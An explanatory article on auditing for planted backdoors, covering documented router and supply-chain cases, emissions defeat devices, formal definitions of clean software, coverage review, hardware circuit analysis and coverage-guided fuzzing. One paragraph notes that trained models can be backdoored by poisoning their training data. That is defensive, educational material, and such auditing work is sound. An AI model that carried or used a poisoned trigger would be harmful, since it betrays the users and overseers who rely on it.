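# Finding planted backdoors in software and trained models: what tests miss and what coverage-guided search can find

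## What a planted backdoor is and what an audit has to find

A backdoor in software is a hidden function, planted on purpose, that gives anyone who knows how to activate it access or other effects the user never agreed to. The input that activates it is called the trigger, and is often a short sequence of bytes such as a password or a word in a network message. The program behaves as documented on every other input, so it can pass all of its tests, because test writers choose inputs they know about and the trigger is not among them. An audit for backdoors is an attempt to find such a function, or to gain some confidence that there is none, before people rely on the program.

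### Four parts and three views of a system

In 2000 Zhang and Paxson informally defined a backdoor as a mechanism secretly added to a computer system to make unauthorised access easier. In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon found this definition too general to reason with because it doesn't say what a backdoor consists of. They split a backdoor into four parts and argued that it cannot function without all of them. The input source is where the activating data come from, such as a network connection, the keyboard, or the system clock if the backdoor opens during a certain period. The trigger is the condition that the data must satisfy. (The word also commonly means the data themselves, and an auditor who searches for a trigger is searching for an input that meets the condition.) The payload is what the program does next to reach the privileged state, in which whoever uses the backdoor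 has rights or information that the program should have withheld.

A login page has these parts too, since it takes input, checks it and grants privileges. A backdoor differs in who knows about the path. Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states S, including an initial state; a set of conditions Σ; and a function δ: S × Σ → S that gives the next state for a state and a condition. They describe the same system with several such machines, including one for the system its developer knows, one for the system that exists, such as the program running on a router, and one for the system its user expects. A backdoor is at least partly present in the first two and absent from the user's.

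| Construct | System the developer knows | System that exists | System the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented administrator access | present | present | present |
| Intentional backdoor | present | present | absent |
| Deniable backdoor | unknown | present | absent |
| Accidental vulnerability | absent | present | absent |

The developer's column is the hardest to fill in because it concerns intention. Thomas and Francillon count a backdoor as intentional whenever explicit code leads from the trigger to the payload, as a comparison with a fixed password does. When the path runs through a bug, such as a missing check on the length of an input, they call the construct deniable if other evidence suggests it was deliberate and accidental if none does. Nobody can tell those two apart on technical grounds alone. This has been less of a problem in practice, because all eleven real backdoors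 they analysed were explicit code, so none was deniable.

The user's column is also a problem, because users expect different things. One buyer's contract may include a remote maintenance function that would be a backdoor for another buyer. An auditor has to establish what the user agreed to before calling anything hidden.

Whoever plants an explicit backdoor designs the state it triggers and writes the path to it, whereas an attacker who exploits an ordinary bug drives the program into a state its developer never designed. When the backdoor's trigger arrives, the program does what the person who planted it intended, so there is no reason for it to crash or report an error. Marcozzi and Kokkonis make this point in *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline* about automated testing tools, most of which look for crashes.

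### A password check with two planted lines

Sudo is a Unix command that runs another command as a different and usually more privileged user, once it has checked the password of the person asking. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, use it for an invented example. Their listing is a ten-line function in the programming language C. Stripped of C's punctuation, it comes to this:

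```
1   result = outcome of the normal password check
2   if the password is exactly "let_me_in":
3       result = success
4   return result
```

Line 1 is legitimate. It passes the typed password to sudo's existing check, which returns success or failure. *ROSA* (2025), the BINSEC project's summary of its own work, assumes that this check is sound and that it cryptographically compares the password with a stored hash, a scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover the password.

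The planted code begins at line 2, which compares the typed text with nine fixed characters. If they differ, the program skips line 3, and line 4 returns the result from line 1, as in the clean version. If they match, line 3 overwrites that result, and line 4 returns the same result as a normal success. The rest of sudo then starts the requested command with the requested user's rights, regardless of who typed the characters or whether the normal check had rejected them.

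Here the input source is the text sudo receives as a password, the trigger is the nine characters, and the payload is the single assignment in line 3. The privileged state is the command running under an account such as root, which has unlimited rights on Unix. Legitimate users reach that state every day by other routes, so an auditor who looked for unusual end states would see nothing wrong.

Anyone who reads the example's source code will notice the fixed password. The backdoor is harder to find in the compiled program, because the two planted lines become only a few machine instructions, and the sudo program that Kokkonis and colleagues tested is 8.4 megabytes.

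CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a case with almost the same structure in *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor* (2026). The backdoor is in the firmware, or built-in software, of several Tenda routers. The login function first checks the password in the normal way. If that check fails, the function compares the typed text with a second password stored in the device's configuration. A match gives administrator rights under any username. Because the second password is not in the code, a search of the program for a suspicious fixed password could miss it. An anonymous reporter brought the case to CERT/CC, which published it on July 6. On July 31 Tenda confirmed the backdoor and said that it had released patched firmware for all affected models.

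### Documented cases

Kokkonis and colleagues distinguish two ways backdoors have reached users. A manufacturer or one of its suppliers can ship a backdoor inside a device, or an attacker can slip one into an open-source program that many other programs depend on, which is called a software supply-chain attack. The table has four cases of each.

| Program | Where the backdoor was | How it came to light |
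|---|---|---|
| Belkin router firmware (2018) | A debugging page in the web interface | A public report, then comparison of firmware from other devices |
| D-Link router firmware (2013) | The web server's password check | A researcher disassembled the firmware |
| Linksys router firmware (2013) | A network service from a supplier | A port scan, then reading of the firmware |
| Tenda router firmware (2013) | An addition to the web server | A researcher unpacked and read the firmware |
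| ProFTPD, a file server (2010) | Source archive on the project's download server | A user noticed the altered code |
| vsFTPd, a file server (2011) | Source archive on the project's download site | Someone alerted the author |
| PHP, a programming language (2021) | The project's source repository | Maintainers noticed the changes |
| xz, a compression tool (2024) | The project's release archives | An engineer investigated slow logins |

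According to iTnews' *Backdoor found in D-Link routers*, Craig Heffner, a specialist in embedded systems, found the backdoor by disassembling the firmware of D-Link's DIR-100 router, which means turning its machine code back into readable instructions. He came across an unfamiliar authentication function. The router's web server skipped the password check for any request in which the browser identified itself by one particular string. CERT/CC's *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013) lists eight affected D-Link models and three Planex models that are probably affected. It does not establish where in the supply chain the code entered, because a third company may have built the devices for both brands.

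Heffner (2013), in *Reverse Engineering a D-Link Backdoor*, guessed that the developers added the bypass so the router's own programs could change settings through the web server. If that is right, nobody meant to attack the customers. The bypass is still a backdoor, because the developers wrote it deliberately, the users did not know about it, and it works for anyone who learns the string.

Something similar may explain the older Tenda case. Packet Storm's *From China With Love Tendas Backdoor* reproduces the finder's account of the W302R model, whose web server is a modified open-source program. Before the server begins answering page requests, it starts a second task that listens on a separate port for packets beginning with a fixed nine-byte string. One kind of packet makes the router run any command as root and send back the output. The function names suggest a factory tool. The port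 was open only to the local network, which limited the danger, but anyone who could join the router's wireless network could reach it.

Eloi Vanderbeken found the Linksys backdoor after a forgotten password locked him out of his family's router, according to Hackaday's *Keeping the family off the net with an undocumented backdoor* (2014). He scanned the router for open network ports and found one that belonged to an undocumented service. A web search turned up only speculation, so he downloaded the firmware, located the service and worked out how it functioned. In *How Sercomm saved my Easter!*, Vanderbeken (2014) attributes the backdoor to the supplier Sercomm and counts 24 vulnerable models under four brands, with some 6,000 vulnerable routers reachable over the internet.

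Vanderbeken also examined the patch that followed and found the service still in the firmware. It no longer listened to the network by default, but a specially formed packet from the local network or the internet provider would switch it back on. He concluded that the backdoor was deliberate. The patch is much better evidence for that than the original service, which could have been left over from debugging.

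The Belkin backdoor is a hidden page that passes commands to the operating system as root. Wadeek (2018) reported it in a single model in *Belkin N600DB Wireless Router*. Toterhi (2018), in *Hunting for Backdoors in IoT Firmware at Unprecedented Scale*, looked for it elsewhere by comparing file fingerprints, which are similar for similar files. He found it in 28 other devices from Belkin and three other makers, although whether anyone can reach the page depends on how the device is configured. His three-month survey of 8,758 internet-connected products found four verified backdoors in 75 devices and eleven unverified ones in 107. The verified backdoors affect 0.9% of the products surveyed, and including the unverified ones raises the share to 2.1%. Neither figure includes backdoors that his methods missed.

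A router backdoor from August 2026 fits the idea of a trigger only loosely, because no secret word protects it. Baines reports in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that every firmware image on the download page of the manufacturer Zbtlink contains a remote-control program, which starts with the router under a name that imitates part of the operating system. The program connects to an outside server and runs whatever command the server returns, with root privileges. Tests that send requests to the router would miss it because it opens no port. An auditor watching outgoing traffic would soon see it, because it tries to make contact about every 35 seconds, according to *CVE-2026-66747 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

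Researchers customarily give a maker time to prepare a fix before they publish a vulnerability, but Baines did not do this for Zbtlink. He argued that the custom assumes the maker did not intend the defect, and here Zbtlink's own start-up script launches the program.

### What an auditor can run and read

A conformance test gives a program a chosen input and checks that the result matches the specification, which states what the program should do. For sudo, one such test enters the right password and checks that the command runs, and another enters a wrong password and checks that sudo refuses to run it. The backdoored version passes both tests. Fuzzing runs the program on a very large number of generated inputs instead of chosen ones.

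Coverage is the record of which parts of the code a run has reached. Testers usually count it in edges, the jumps from one block of code to another. In the sudo example, the jump into line 3 is an edge that no ordinary password triggers.

An oracle is the rule that decides whether a program's behaviour on an input is suspicious. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but the planted lines in sudo don't cause any. A better oracle can use system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program can affect the world outside itself only through these requests. Sudo makes one set of system calls to print an error message and another to start a command, so the oracle can flag any run in which a wrong password leads to the second set.

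Thomas and Francillon assume only that the analyst has the program and can read it with a disassembler and watch it run in a debugger. The analyst uses these to reconstruct a state machine of the system. Thomas and Francillon count a backdoor as detected once the reconstruction contains the trigger, the payload, a way to reach the trigger and a path from there to a privileged state. By that standard, an odd string in a program is only a lead, and so is a hidden command shell until someone shows how an input reaches it.

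Many auditors have only the binary, the compiled program, to work from. Suppliers of proprietary components and device firmware often withhold the source code and the development history, as Kokkonis and colleagues point out, and reading a binary by hand takes so long that often nobody does it. The firmware of one router can hold hundreds of programs. Fuzzers can run a binary inside an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, but the binary runs more slowly there.

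If the source is available, an auditor can read the logic directly. A specification is the best evidence of what the user expects. Existing tests show which behaviour somebody has already checked, and their inputs can serve as seeds, the examples a fuzzer starts from. Earlier versions narrow the search to what has changed. With a version history, the auditor can also identify who made a change and when, which can help show whether it was intentional. Thomas and Francillon cite a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003.

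Some products also contain a trained model, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, called weights. Someone can plant a backdoor in the model by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on any input and inspect every number in it, but won't find a line of code that compares the input with a fixed string.

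## What a passed conformance suite shows

A conformance suite is a set of conformance tests that together cover a specification. Many programs have passed such a suite before an audit, so the auditor can start by assessing how much those passes show.

### From specification to tests

Cryptography has unusually orderly conformance suites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard for AES, a widely used cipher, and a separate document with tests based on it. The tests come with test vectors, which pair inputs with the outputs that a correct implementation must give. Accredited outside laboratories do the testing, according to NIST. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* lists the implementations that have passed. With a 128-bit key, AES accepts 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of key and data block, so any suite can try only a tiny fraction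 of them.

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a paper on exposing software that cheats in tests, uses a general theory of how to derive a suite. It treats the specification R as a machine and each possible sequence of inputs and outputs as a trace. A program I conforms to R if, for every trace σ of R,

out(I after σ) ⊆ out(R after σ)

This means that after any sequence the specification describes, the program may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. A test generator can apply this rule directly. At each step it stops and reports a pass, sends another input, or reads an output and reports a failure if the specification doesn't allow it. In theory these tests can expose every program that breaks the rule, but there may be infinitely many tests, and a real suite can include only a finite number.

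The rule covers only traces of R. If a file server's specification doesn't describe a command, no trace contains that command and the generator never sends it. Kokkonis and colleagues mention such a backdoor, in which a non-standard command gives root access to the machine running the file server.

The sudo example is different because its specification does cover the trigger. "let_me_in" is a wrong password, and sudo should refuse it like any other. But there are too many wrong passwords to test, so testers try a few and assume the program refuses the rest too. The planted comparison makes that assumption false for exactly one password.

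### The odds of hitting the trigger

The trigger is nine bytes long, so there are 256⁹ inputs of the right length, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, and only one opens the backdoor. At 10,000 tries a second, trying them all would take about 15 billion years, and a day of random guessing would have about one chance in 5.5 trillion of finding the trigger.

An auditor could narrow the search by assuming that the trigger is readable text. The full search takes about two million years with the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard. With only lower-case letters and the underscore, it takes 24 years, or nine days on a thousand machines. But the auditor knows neither the alphabet nor the length, and each extra character in the trigger multiplies the time by the size of the alphabet. Coverage feedback shortens the search far more, because it can let a fuzzer find the characters a few at a time.

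Testers sometimes sum up a run without failures by the "rule of three". If a program passes N randomly drawn tests, its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To derive the rule, let p be the unknown probability that a randomly drawn input makes the program fail. If the draws are independent, the program passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

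(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If the failure rate were above this limit, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a tester draws 100,000 nine-byte passwords at random and the backdoored sudo rejects them all. The rule puts the failure rate below 0.00003, or about one input in 33,000. That limit is correct, since the real rate is one in 4.7 × 10²¹, but it offers no protection against whoever planted the backdoor, because they can type the trigger and get in every time. Bringing the limit down to the real rate would take about 1.4 × 10²² tests, or 45 billion years.

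The rule holds for inputs from the same source as the tests, so it can estimate how often ordinary users will run into a fault. Most conformance suites don't support even that estimate, because someone chose their inputs instead of drawing them at random.

A processor that multiplies just one pair of numbers incorrectly can expose a secret key. Biham, Carmeli and Shamir described such "bug attacks" in 2008. The error may be accidental or planted. An attacker who knows the pair can construct a message that makes a computer multiply those two numbers while decrypting with the key, and the wrong result reveals information about the key. With RSA, a widely used encryption method, a single message can be enough to recover the whole key.

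A processor that multiplies 64-bit numbers must handle 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing every pair at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A processor that got one pair wrong would therefore pass any realistic test and almost never affect an ordinary user. A similar arithmetic bug in version 0.9.8g of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, allowed researchers to recover a server's private key with 633 queries.

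### Software that recognised its test

A backdoor like the one in sudo does nothing on almost every input. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, kept emissions low in the official test and let them rise in ordinary driving.

Before a car goes on sale, regulators have its exhaust measured on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed speed profile called a test cycle. The test conditions, including the cycle, are public so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, but this also lets a carmaker program an engine to recognise when it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of doing this. According to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, and in normal driving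 the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out the mechanism from the firmware and engineering documents that circulate among car tuners. If temperatures and air pressure were within set ranges when the engine started, the software went into test mode. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time it had been moving. The firmware contained pairs of curves, seven in an earlier version and ten in a later one, and each pair gave the smallest and largest distance that would fit a test profile at each moment. Once the distance had fallen outside the limits of every pair, the software switched to its normal driving mode. From 2009, some profiles also included the steering wheel angle, because a driver has little reason to turn the wheel when the car is being tested on rollers.

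Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, describes the check in its documents as a "customer-specific acoustic condition". Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the mechanism, legally called a defeat device, and that Volkswagen enabled it. They also wrote a program that searches firmware for the check, and it identified 406 potential defeat devices in 926 firmware images. They found a simpler defeat device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X.

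An earlier example is from General Motors, which from 1991 to 1995 ran the engines of some Cadillacs on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This raised their carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, but official tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed any of these devices. A thousand passes would have satisfied the rule of three but shown nothing about driving on a road, because the software checked for the conditions that differed between the road and the test. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers on the Volkswagen study, told UC San Diego that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". The same problem can arise with ordinary software if its developer knows the suite in advance.

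### Defining clean software

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, tried to state exactly what is wrong with such programs. They call software "doped" if its maker has hidden a function in it to favour some party against the interest of the user or society. Intention is very hard to establish, so their formal definitions leave it out and compare different runs of the same program.

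They treat a program S as a function of a parameter p and an input i. In their printer example, p is the ink cartridge and i is the document. The definitions assume a contract that states which parameters are of interest, such as all compatible cartridges, and which inputs are standard. The program is *clean* if

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

for all parameters of interest p and p′ and every standard input i. A printer that refuses a compatible cartridge from another brand isn't clean. A printer that offers an extra file format only with its maker's own cartridges can be, because documents in the new format aren't standard inputs.

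Software that recognises its test also satisfies this definition. The standard inputs for a car are those of the official test, where the software works as it should, and the definition places no condition on any other input. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore added a stronger one that extends to inputs near the standard ones. It needs a distance d_In between inputs, a distance d_Out between outputs, and two tolerances, κ_i and κ_o. A program that gives one output for each input is *robustly clean* if, for every standard input i and any other input i′,

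d_In(i, i′) ≤ κ_i implies d_Out(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κ_o

So a small departure from the official test is allowed to change the output only a little. If the program can give several outputs for the same input, each possible output of one run must be within κ_o of some possible output of the other. A third definition, *f-clean*, replaces the two fixed tolerances with a function f, so the outputs may differ by at most f(d_In(i, i′)). The contract can then allow larger output differences for inputs that are further apart.

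The paper illustrates robust cleanness with an invented engine. The throttle position x lies between 0 and 2, and the official test uses only positions up to 1. Emissions are x³ divided by twice the dose of a cleaning fluid. A clean program always injects x², which gives emissions of x/2. A doped program does the same in the test range but injects only x outside it, where emissions rise to x²/2.

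Suppose the contract lets emissions differ by at most 1 between any two throttle positions. At positions 1 and 2 the honest program emits 0.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5. The doped program emits 0.5 and 2, and the difference of 1.5 breaks the contract.

### Driving close to the official cycle

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* applies robust cleanness to a real car, a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. The car's official test was the New European Driving Cycle, which lasts 1,180 seconds. The contract covered any drive whose speed stayed within 15 km/h of the official cycle's throughout, and it allowed nitrogen oxide emissions to differ from those in the official test by at most 180 milligrams per kilometre.

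| Drive | Change to the official cycle | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Difference (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | none | 180 | – |
| Harder acceleration | 1.5 m/s² instead of 0.94 in one repeated phase | 204 | 24 |
| Wavering speed | speed rises and falls by up to 5 km/h | 584 | 404 |

The drive with wavering speed broke the contract. Its speed stayed within 14 km/h of the official drive's, but it produced more than three times as much nitrogen oxide. It also produced slightly less carbon dioxide, so burning more fuel can't explain the increase.

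This is a good reason to examine the engine software, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat. The researchers chose the tolerances themselves, and their result for the official cycle didn't match the car's data sheet. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, also note that an emission cleaning system can go through internal phases that an observer can't predict, which limits comparisons between drives.

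They tested the same model again in November 2020, with the official preparation of the car and controlled air temperature. They also extended the definition to allow differences in timing. A human driver is often a second early or late, so the older definition could treat two nearly identical drives as too far apart to compare. With the extension, they could rearrange parts of the cycle or drive it twice in a row, and they detected a case of doping that robust cleanness misses. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) added an automated search that steers towards the drives most likely to break the contract.

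Passing such tests doesn't prove that a program is robustly clean, because each test observes a single run and part of the definition concerns all the runs the program could have produced.

Testing under conditions close to the official cycle works well for software that recognises its test, because the unwanted behaviour begins as soon as conditions move away from the test. In the backdoored sudo, only one password triggers the unwanted behaviour. If the contract counts wrong passwords as standard inputs, this sudo isn't robustly clean, since "let_me_in" and "let_me_on" differ by one letter and have very different effects. But a tester has to type the trigger to see this, and varying an ordinary wrong password is very unlikely to produce it.

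### Explaining the code that never ran

An auditor can learn more from the suite by rerunning it with coverage measurement and then explaining every line the tests did not reach. This first step takes little work because it requires no new tests and no guess at the trigger.

Take the two sudo tests described earlier, one with the right password and one with a wrong password. The first column shows how often each line of the listing ran:

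```
runs   line
  2     1   result = outcome of the normal password check
  2     2   if the password is exactly "let_me_in":
  0     3       result = success
  2     4   return result
```

Line 3 never ran, so the auditor checks line 2 to see what would make it run and finds the trigger. The auditor then looks for a requirement that sudo accept this password from everyone. There is none, so line 3 is unexplained and the auditor has found the backdoor.

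In a real program the list of unexecuted lines can be long, and many of them will be legitimate. Code that handles a full disk, for instance, doesn't run unless a test simulates one. The auditor can shorten the list by writing more tests from the specification. If a new test reaches a line and the result is right, that line at least has a documented purpose. The auditor then has to read the remaining lines.

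Edge coverage is a better measure than line coverage. A line can contain both a condition and the action that depends on it, and a tool that counts lines may mark that line as run even if the action never happened.

The auditor should also measure coverage on the release that users will install. In the ProFTPD, vsFTPd and xz cases, the backdoor was in archives that users downloaded, so a coverage report on the source repository could have missed it. If only the binary is available, an emulator can record coverage as it runs the program, but the auditor then has to explain machine instructions instead of lines of source code.

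The aviation industry has made this kind of review a routine part of certification. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards organisation RTCA, is the main standard for software on board aircraft. Developers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests cover. The required coverage depends on how dangerous a failure would be. For major failures, the tests must reach every statement. For hazardous failures, they must also take every decision both ways. For catastrophic failures, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

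Developers then have to account for any code that the tests did not reach. DO-178C sorts the possible explanations into four groups.

| Why the code did not run | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| The tests miss part of a requirement | Add or correct tests |
| The requirements are incomplete or wrong | Correct the requirements and test again |
| The code is extraneous: no requirement calls for it | Remove it and check the effects |
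| The code is deactivated: it has a requirement but is not meant to run, or runs only in certain configurations | Show that it cannot run by accident, and test it in any configuration that uses it |

Line 3 of the sudo listing is extraneous code. In DO-178C, "dead code" is extraneous code that cannot run in any configuration. Line 3 isn't dead code, because it runs when given the right nine characters.

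Under DO-178C, coverage counts only if it comes from tests based on requirements. Without this rule, developers could write a test just to make line 3 run, which would raise the coverage figure without showing why the line is there.

The standard is meant to catch mistakes, and it relies on developers to classify their own code honestly. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer has to classify the code independently. Some code will be hard to classify. The older Tenda backdoor looked like a factory tool, and D-Link's bypass may have served the router's own programs. The maker could write a requirement for either afterwards. The auditor would then have a documented function to assess, and could ask whether users had agreed to it.

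### Unused circuits in chips

Engineers describe a chip in code before a factory makes it, and they run large test suites on that description. Someone who works on the design or supplies a ready-made part of it could plant a backdoor that these tests never activate. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, used the existing tests to look for such backdoors. Checking which lines had run missed some of the attacks they had built for their experiments, so they looked instead for circuits that had no effect during the tests.

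Their method, Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), first lists every pair of signals where data flows from one to the other, directly or through other parts of the circuit. It then simulates the design on the test suite and compares the two signals in each pair at every step, allowing for delays. UCI drops a pair if its signals ever differ, because the circuitry between them has had some effect. It flags the remaining pairs as suspicious, because a plain wire could replace the circuitry between the two signals without changing any test result.

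One of the planted circuits could switch the processor into supervisor mode, which gives a program full privileges. During the tests, the circuit passed the current mode on unchanged. The signals before and after it were therefore always equal, so UCI flagged the pair.

The researchers tried three attacks on the core of Leon3, a processor design that follows the SPARC standard. The second attack gave a program access to any part of memory, and the third was the trigger for a hidden program inside the processor. They ran Leon3's own tests, then the official SPARC conformance tests, then five tests of their own for instructions the other two suites had not covered. The table gives the number of suspicious pairs left after each stage.

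| Attack | At the start | After Leon3's tests | After SPARC's tests | After five more tests | Of these, from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor mode | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory access | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Hidden program | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

At least one pair from each attack remained on the final list, along with 38 false alarms. The SPARC suite cleared only 16 pairs, perhaps because it repeated much of what Leon3's tests had already covered. The five extra tests cleared 48. In software too, tests aimed at the gaps in a coverage report are likely to remove more false alarms than another general suite.

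Engineers could examine 39 pairs by hand, but Hicks and colleagues automated this step as well. Their system, BlueChip, replaces each suspicious circuit with a direct connection and adds a check that interrupts the processor whenever the original circuit would have acted differently. Software then carries out the interrupted instruction by other means, so a false alarm slows the processor a little but doesn't break it. BlueChip blocked all three attacks, but the system could not continue running after the memory attack. The test programs slowed by less than 2% on average.

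In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues later showed that malicious circuits can pass the tests and still escape detection by UCI. Defenders responded with static analysis, which examines the design and so doesn't depend on which tests are run. It estimates how often each input to a circuit can affect the output, and flags inputs that almost never do.

The comparison in the sudo listing shows why this can work. A circuit for it would compare 72 bits with a fixed value. Changing a given bit alters the result only if the other 71 bits already match, which happens for 2 of the 2⁷² possible inputs. The analysis can calculate this from the circuit without finding the trigger. Legitimate circuits that compare long values have the same property, so an engineer still has to check what each flagged circuit is for.

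## Searching for a trigger with coverage feedback

A coverage report lists the code that tests did not reach, after they have finished. A fuzzer can use the same measurements during a search to select which inputs to develop further. Michal Zalewski released a widely used fuzzer of this kind, AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), in 2013, and volunteers now maintain its successor, AFL++. Neither fuzzer needs a description of the input format.

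### The search loop

The search consists of one step of preparation and then a loop:

1. A modified compiler inserts a few instructions into each block of the program, so that every run records the edges it takes.
2. The fuzzer runs the program on the auditor's seeds and puts them in a queue.
3. It picks an input from the queue and makes many altered copies.
4. It runs the program on each copy and compares the recorded edges with those from all earlier runs.
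5. If a copy reached a new edge, the fuzzer adds it to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise it discards the copy. Then it returns to step 3.

Each change is small and mostly blind, but the queue preserves the useful ones, so a complicated input can build up over many generations.

AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz*, which describes the original design, shows how the program records its edges without slowing down much. The compiler gives each block a random number. A table of 65,536 counters, called the map, stores the edges. Whenever a run enters a block, the inserted code does the following:

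```
map[this block's number XOR previous] += 1
previous = this block's number, shifted right by one bit
```

XOR combines two numbers bit by bit, so each pair of blocks leads to one position in the map. The shift preserves the direction of the jump. If two blocks are numbered 12 and 5, a jump from 12 to 5 increments counter 3, and a jump from 5 to 12 increments counter 14. Without the shift, both jumps would increment counter 9.

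The fuzzer sorts each edge's count into one of eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps an input that moves an edge into a group that is new for that edge. Taking an edge twice instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not.

Two edges can share a position in the map. AFL++ reports a collision rate of about 7% for a program with 10,000 branches and 30% for one with 50,000. If the planted edge shares its position with an ordinary one, the fuzzer may discard the input that triggered the backdoor. A larger map makes this less likely.

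In step 3, AFL starts with systematic changes. It flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small numbers, and inserts values that often cause errors, such as zero or the largest possible integer. Later it makes several random changes at once, deletes or duplicates pieces of the input, and joins two inputs from the queue.

The whitepaper compares several rules for step 5 on GNU patch, a program that applies a file of edits to a text. The only seed was a text file with no edits.

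| Inputs the fuzzer kept | Edges reached | Best input it built |
|---|---|---|
| None: the seed alone | 163 | – |
| None, after one round of changes | 205 | First 2 bytes of a patch file |
| None, after about as many rounds as the guided searches | 265 | First 4 bytes of a patch file |
| Those that reached new blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid patch file |
| Those that reached new edges | 2,070 | A patch file with one edit |
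| Those with new edges or new counts | 2,597 | A patch file with four edits |

Running the search without feedback for many more rounds of changes added only 60 edges. The search with the full rule reached almost ten times as many edges as this longer blind search.

### A JPEG file from the word "hello"

Zalewski demonstrated the effect in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He used AFL to fuzz djpeg, a program that reads JPEG images, with a text file containing only "hello" as the seed. A JPEG file must begin with the bytes FF and D8 in hexadecimal, so djpeg rejected "hello".

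Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried FF as the first byte. Djpeg still rejected the file with the same kind of error message, but the program had taken a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the input. Further changes to that input soon set the second byte to D8, and djpeg then reported that the file ended too early. The search went on to build the internal tables of a JPEG file piece by piece. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs, it produced its first valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. With this image as a seed, AFL quickly produced many others.

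Looking only at djpeg's output would have given little reason to prefer a file beginning with FF to the original, but edge coverage showed a difference between them. Coverage feedback can help a search for a backdoor in the same way if the program checks the trigger in small steps.

In the same post, Zalewski warned that AFL might never get past a check that compares a whole string with a fixed password. The backdoored sudo contains this kind of check.

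### Splitting a comparison into single bytes

A processor can compare four bytes in one instruction, and the result is either equal or not equal. A guess with three correct bytes takes the same edge as a guess with none, so the fuzzer discards it. Four bytes have 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, and trying them all at 10,000 a second takes about five days.

Suppose the trigger is the word "open". The compiler can replace the single comparison with four smaller ones:

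```
before:   if the first four bytes are "open":
              run the hidden code

after:    if byte 1 is "o":
              if byte 2 is "p":
                  if byte 3 is "e":
                      if byte 4 is "n":
                          run the hidden code
```

The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now leads to a new edge. Once the fuzzer has found the "o", it keeps that input and next needs to find only the "p". Each byte has 256 possible values, so the whole word takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or a tenth of a second. For the nine characters in the sudo example, the same calculation gives 2,304 tries instead of 4.7 × 10²¹.

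A developer known as laf-intel announced this technique on AFL's mailing list in August 2016, in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. AFL++ has since adopted it. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the compiler splits 64-, 32- and 16-bit comparisons into 8-bit ones and rewrites calls to the standard string-comparison functions. AFL++ leaves this off by default, so the auditor has to turn it on before compiling the program.

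Real searches need far more than 1,024 tries, because the fuzzer also has to find which input bytes the program compares with the trigger. Suppose the input is 100 bytes long and each try sets one random byte to a random value. Each try then has a 1 in 25,600 chance of getting the next trigger byte right. Finding all four bytes takes about 102,400 tries on average, or ten seconds.

The fuzzer also divides its time among all the inputs in the queue. With 3,000 inputs and equal shares, the ten seconds become more than eight hours. Some changes damage another part of the input, so the program rejects it before reaching the comparison. These figures are rough, but they show why an audit takes hours or days even when every byte gives feedback.

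Konstantin Serebryany replied on the mailing list with a variant he had built into another fuzzer, libFuzzer. The variant counts how many bits differ between the two sides of a comparison and treats each new count as new coverage. He tried it without seeds on a program that reads a font format. After about 1.1 million runs, the variant reached 173 edges, whereas ordinary coverage feedback reached only 24 after about twice as many runs.

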